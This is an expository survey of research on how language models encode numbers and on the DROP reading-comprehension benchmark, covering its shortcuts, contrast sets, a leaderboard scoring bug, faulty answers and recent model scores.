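Later research has strengthened the finding that embeddings contain the values of numbers. The Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 language models have a separate vector for every integer from 0 to 999, so, as with GloVe, a probe cannot succeed just by reading digits. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the exact value of almost every number in most of these models, including numbers left out of the probe's training. The same probe scored zero on random vectors and when the team shuffled the vectors among the numbers.

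Their probe worked because it tested for waves, which act like the hands of a clock. One hand might go round once every ten numbers and so show the last digit, while another goes round once every hundred. For a number *n* and a hand with period *T*, the position is given by sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*). It takes several hands together to identify the number. A linear probe fits a single direction in which the numbers steadily increase, and it misses much of this detail. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found that linear probes worked fairly well for small ranges and worse for large ones.

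*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, by contrast, describes number embeddings as separate categories with no guaranteed order, and cites a projection in which successive integers do not line up. The paper is right that nothing in the design guarantees an order, but the projection is poor evidence that the order is missing, because numbers arranged in waves would not line up there either.

A network that represents numbers as waves can also add them by rotation. Turning a clock hand by *a* and then by *b* leaves it at *a* + *b*, and the network can calculate the new position from the old ones, since cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies that found this method in a small network trained to add on a clock face, and a related one in general language models,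 where the numbers lie on a helix that combines circles with a steady increase. Researchers still disagree about which part matters most. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that size on a logarithmic scale explained 55–63% of the variation in how far apart the models it tested placed different numbers, while the number of digits explained 8–15%.

There is now direct evidence that models use these representations. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) in the smallest Llama 3 model. When the team adjusted those numbers' vectors to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors by pushing the model's internal state towards the pattern for the right answer in the middle of a calculation. This is not a practical way to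 improve arithmetic, because the researchers had to supply the answer, but it shows that the later stages of the model respond to the pattern. Other patterns are possible, though, since OLMo 2 32B shows little sign of waves and gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

A model can also encode which of two numbers is larger and still answer incorrectly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven fairly small models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A probe of the models' internal states identified the larger number 93–99% of the time. The models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time, and two models almost always chose whichever number came second. Further training on such questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Yuchi and colleagues describe the limit of their method as "Probing reveals representation,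 not usage," which applies equally to the probes of 2019.

Numbers split into several pieces remain a weak point. From the representation of a long number's last piece, Štefánik and colleagues could read the piece just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three pieces, roughly a billion and above. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for use in search. Given the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to it than the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen models did so 54% of the time on average (guessing would give 50%), and they were at chance on four-digit integers. Spelling the numbers out in words helped most models only slightly, so division into pieces cannot be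 the whole problem. The test is also stricter than a probe, because a vector may contain "20%" without being any closer to "over 15%" as a result.

### The frequency effect since 2022

The closest thing to a causal test of the frequency effect used comparisons rather than arithmetic. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often in the training text, but Brazil is about fifteen times as large. Early in training, the models tended to choose the more frequent name. Later they favoured the name in a particular position, either first or last, and then, with enough relevant examples, they learned to compare the sizes.

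When the team evened out how often the countries appeared in the training text, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker, so frequency was at least partly its cause. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, which may have contributed. In models trained on ordinary, uneven text, the preference faded but never quite disappeared. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, though the researchers could only observe these models and couldn't change their training text.

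Other evidence on the effect of frequency is mixed. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links the wrong digits that models produce to the uneven frequency of digits in training text, and reports that disabling certain neurons corrected some of the errors. Deng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models. However, they estimated frequency indirectly, from vector lengths, and an advantage would be hard to detect in models that score close to chance.

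For simple addition, any gap must now be small in the better models. Kadlčík and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.24% for Llama 3 8B on sums of two numbers below 500. The gap can be at most ten times the error rate, so it was no more than 2.4 points on those questions, compared with 16.8 points for GPT-J-6B on a different, easier set.

Models can also learn to write out the steps of a multiplication. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models that had seen worked steps in only a tenth or a quarter of their training examples got almost no multiplications right at first. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they wrote longer responses and reached 100%. GPT-J-6B had to give the product immediately, so its 35.9% is a poor guide to models that write out the steps.

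## Can DROP be answered by shortcuts, and what does a score on it mean today?

DROP contains shortcuts, and some of its makers described them a year after its release. Their 2020 contrast-set paper, which Singh co-wrote, lists three patterns. When a question begins "How many", the most frequent answer is 2. Questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph, and histories mostly tell events in the order they happened, so a system can often choose whichever event comes first. A large share of the questions need only one step of reasoning. Gardner and colleagues attribute these patterns to the crowd workers' habits.

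The low scores of systems that saw only the question (8.6 F1) or only the passage (2.3) had not ruled out such shortcuts. A system needs both the question and the passage to pick the event that the passage mentions first, but it doesn't need to understand dates. Those scores are also averages over all kinds of question. The either-or comparisons that Wallace and colleagues picked out make up 5% of the development set, so a system that got all of them right from the wording alone, and everything else wrong, would score only 5. Answering "2" by habit needs only the question, so it probably adds little to the score by itself, but a model that reads the passage can still give that answer when it fails to count.

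### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner and colleagues' remedy was to edit existing test questions. A contrast set is a test question together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. Because the edits are small, the wording that a shortcut relies on stays in place while the answer changes. The team edited DROP in three ways:

- **Added steps:** Questions about football often had several steps already, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first touchdown and its last. Questions about other passages mostly did not, so the team added steps to them, following patterns common in the training data.
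- **Reversed meaning:** "Shortest" became "longest", "later" became "earlier", and "How many countries" became "Which countries".
- **Reordered events:** The team swapped the two events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or changed their dates.

One of the passages reports that the Spanish regained Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625, and then describes an autumn battle. If asked which happened first, a system that always picks the event mentioned first will be right. If an editor changes the battle's date to the previous year without changing its place in the text, that system will be wrong, but a careful reader should still answer correctly.

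The team tested MTMSN, the model by Hu and colleagues that combines BERT with counting and arithmetic. Its F1 fell from 79.9 on the original test set to 54.2 on 947 edited questions, the largest drop among the ten datasets in the study. The team also measured contrast consistency:

consistency = sets in which every answer is right / all sets

A model passes a set only if it also answers the original question correctly. MTMSN passed 39.0% of 623 sets. This is better than it sounds, because the sets average about 2.5 questions each. A model with the same two F1 scores but randomly distributed errors would pass roughly a third of them.

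The type of edit made a large difference. MTMSN scored 67.5 on questions with added steps but only 47.3 on reordered events, the opposite of what one would expect if long chains of reasoning were its main weakness. Guessing between two events would get about half of the reordering questions right, so the lower score suggests that the model relied heavily on the order of the text.

Edited questions might be harder for everyone. To check this, the researchers answered original and edited questions from four of the datasets themselves, and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. DROP was not one of the four. Extra steps make a question harder for people too, so part of the 25.7-point fall may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Reordered events are better evidence of shortcuts, since changing a date adds little difficulty for someone who reads it.

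Contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, because nobody can write every possible variation of a question. Gardner and colleagues say they "only have negative predictive power", and point out that the same is true of ordinary test sets. Contrast sets are quick to write, though, at one to three minutes per edit for most of the datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand edits. The team recommended that new datasets include them from the start, because otherwise researchers will have already drawn conclusions from the original scores by the time someone adds them.

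### Singh on leaderboards

Singh himself made a similar complaint in July 2020. He asked on Twitter whether language models were as good as they seemed on leaderboards, and answered, "We know they're not, but there isn't a structured way to test them." In UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh Wins Best Paper Award at ACL 2020* (2020), he said that models increasingly score higher accuracy than people on tasks that researchers know people do better. He also called the way practitioners test such systems "quite heuristic and ad-hoc".

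Singh, with Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu and Carlos Guestrin, proposed CheckList. In this method, developers list the basic abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and generate many simple test cases for each. In one test, systems that classify messages as positive or negative changed their classification of a thank-you note to an airline when "Chicago" was replaced with "Dallas".

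In April 2022 Singh and Razeghi discussed metrics and the definition of reasoning in Machine Learning Street Talk's *YASAMAN RAZEGHI & Prof. SAMEER SINGH* (2022). Murray reports in *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check* (2022) that the co-host Keith Duggar said the term-frequency study "proves it's not doing reasoning". Razeghi said only that it raised serious concerns about how robust the models' reasoning is. Singh has stayed with the subject, giving a keynote in November 2024 at *GenBench* (2024), a workshop on how to test whether language models generalise.

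### Right answers marked wrong

Shortcuts make a DROP score too high, but the benchmark's scoring program can also make it far too low. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, added DROP to its public ranking of those models. Most of them scored below 10 F1, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face staff and their collaborators traced the problem in *Open LLM Leaderboard* to how the program cleaned up answers and to the symbol that told models to stop writing.

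In one case the right answer was 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then the beginning of an invented passage about the 2011 census. The program handled this as follows:

1. It split the text at characters such as spaces. A line break did not count, so "10" and the next word, "Passage:", stayed together as one unit.
2. It removed punctuation, which took away the colon.
3. It rewrote every unit that was a number as a decimal. The reference answer became "10.0", but the model's "10" was still attached to "Passage" and stayed as it was.
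4. It tidied up the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage", and compared the model's words with the reference.

Because "10" and "10.0" are different strings, the answer scored zero. Even if they had matched, the extra words about the census would have limited F1 to 25.

The model wrote those surplus words because the stop symbol was a full stop. A bare number has no full stop after it, so models that followed the format of the worked examples went on to generate another passage. Better models tended to follow the format more closely and could therefore score lower. The stop symbol also cut off decimals, so a model about to write 12.25 stopped after 12. None of the models the team examined got any decimal answers right.

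Cutting the stored outputs at the first line break brought the DROP scores into line with the models' results on other tests, but could not restore the lost decimals. Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would mean re-running more than half of the examples. The last full update of the ranking had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. The cleaning rules also came from DROP's official code, so fixing them required a new version of the scoring. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking about three weeks after adding it.

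These rules suited the systems of 2019, which returned a bare number or span, but they suit chat models badly. *Operadic consistency* (2026) scored twelve models on DROP with the official rules and again with a rule that compares values, so that "five" and "5" count as the same answer. It then compared each model's accuracy with how often its direct answer agreed with the one it reached by breaking the question into parts. The correlation was 0.86 with the value rule and 0.37 with the official one. Twelve models are not many for a correlation, but the result supports the paper's claim that the official score largely reflects whether a model writes answers in the expected form. Graders for other benchmarks have similar faults. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes some that reject "4.00" when the answer is "4".

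### Faulty questions

Some of DROP's questions are badly written, and some of its answers are wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older tests, including 250 questions from DROP. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. For DROP, they removed 41 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written, and corrected the answers to 6 more. Those 47 questions are 19% of the sample, which is probably an underestimate because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the answer key.

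Two of the wrong answers are counts of days, so a model that counted correctly would lose the point on both questions. A battle ended on September 29 and three executions followed on October 10, which is 11 days later, but DROP's answer is 12. A trade fair ran from 17 to 22 November, which makes six days, but DROP's answer is 5. For the fair, the worker seems to have subtracted one date from the other, as NAQANet would have done.

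Vendrow and colleagues attribute 77% of the models' errors on the original questions to faults in the test. The 24 models made an average of 6.6 errors on the 209 questions that remained. Together with the 77%, that implies about 29 errors on the original 250. The 77% does not include the formatting problems that Hugging Face found, because the team used GPT-4o to accept any answer to the original questions that was equivalent to the official one.

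The human score of 96.4 F1 is hard to reconcile with nearly a fifth of the questions being faulty. One likely reason people did so well is that most of the faulty questions were ambiguous or badly written, and the people tested were DROP's authors, who knew which reading the dataset usually expects. Having several reference answers for each test question also helped.

On the cleaned set, the best models of January 2025 made almost no errors:

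| Model | Errors on 209 questions |
|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 |
| o1, medium effort | 2 |
| o3-mini (high effort), GPT-4o (November), DeepSeek-V3 | 3 each |
| DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 6 each |
| Mistral Small, the weakest of the 24 | 25 |

Finding no errors in 209 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%. The cleaning may also have raised the models' scores slightly, since the team looked for faults only in questions that a model had failed. But these models answered in their own words, with no worked examples and none of NAQANet's special branches for counting and arithmetic.

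One of the remaining errors was part of a pattern. The DROP question was "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" The treaty came second, but nine models chose the blockade, and most of them had just written that it happened first. To test whether the error was isolated, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 short historical passages, then asked about two events from each passage twice, switching the order in which the question named them. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each got more than 85% of these 100 questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

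Those three models could evidently work out the order of events, because random mistakes would not put them so far below chance, but they did not answer the question that was asked. Perhaps they had seen many more questions about what happened first, though the experiment did not test this. Replacing "first" with "second" is the kind of small edit that Gardner and colleagues recommended in 2020. The weakness barely shows in the ordinary DROP score, as the median error rate on the cleaned DROP questions was under 3%.

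### Scores since 2019

Developers still report DROP scores, usually for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives F1 scores for three base models. OpenAI's published results cover its reasoning models up to the middle of 2025. Ecosyste.ms reproduces some of these results, and *OpenAI Simple Evals* summarises them.

| System | Worked examples in the input | F1 |
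|---|---|---|
| NAQANet (2019) | none, trained on DROP | 47.0 |
| MTMSN (2019) | none, trained on DROP | 79.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 3 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, base | 1 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, base | 1 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base | 1 | 88.7 |
| o3, high effort | 3 | 89.8 |
| People (DROP's authors) | | 96.4 |

Scores from different laboratories are not strictly comparable, because each uses its own prompts. For *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon used six worked examples that spell out the reasoning, such as "1958 - 1951 = 7. So the answer is 7". These examples prompt a model to write out its steps and show it how to present the result.

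General-purpose models now routinely handle the arithmetic, counting and comparison that held NAQANet to 47 F1 in 2019. The remaining gap in the table between these models and people is a poor measure of the models' ability. The clearest example is o3-mini, which scored 80.6 on DROP but answered 206 of the 209 cleaned questions correctly (98.6%). The two tests used different prompts and different samples, so faulty questions may not explain the whole difference.

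For the same reason, DROP no longer separates strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost six times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and beats it by 25 points on a test of factual knowledge, but by only 0.1 on DROP, which the DeepSeek report treats as a tie. DROP is still useful for weaker systems. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of how to design models, includes it among fourteen basic tests.

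High scores could also reflect exposure to the test during training. DROP has been public since 2019, and its passages come from Wikipedia. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and without it "there's no way to prove or disprove it," the researcher Erik Arakelyan told Science News in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. DROP's faulty answers offer a little evidence. A model that had memorised the whole answer key would reproduce its mistakes, including the 12 days between the battle and the executions, and would score close to 100. Scores level off just below 90, so memorisation of the whole key is unlikely.

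A model's score on DROP may partly reflect exposure to the benchmark or memory of the history its passages describe. For example, a model that already knows when the Treaty of Constantinople was signed can answer some questions without reading the passage carefully. Editing the dates in the passages is a better test of reading, because a model that relies on memory will give the old date.
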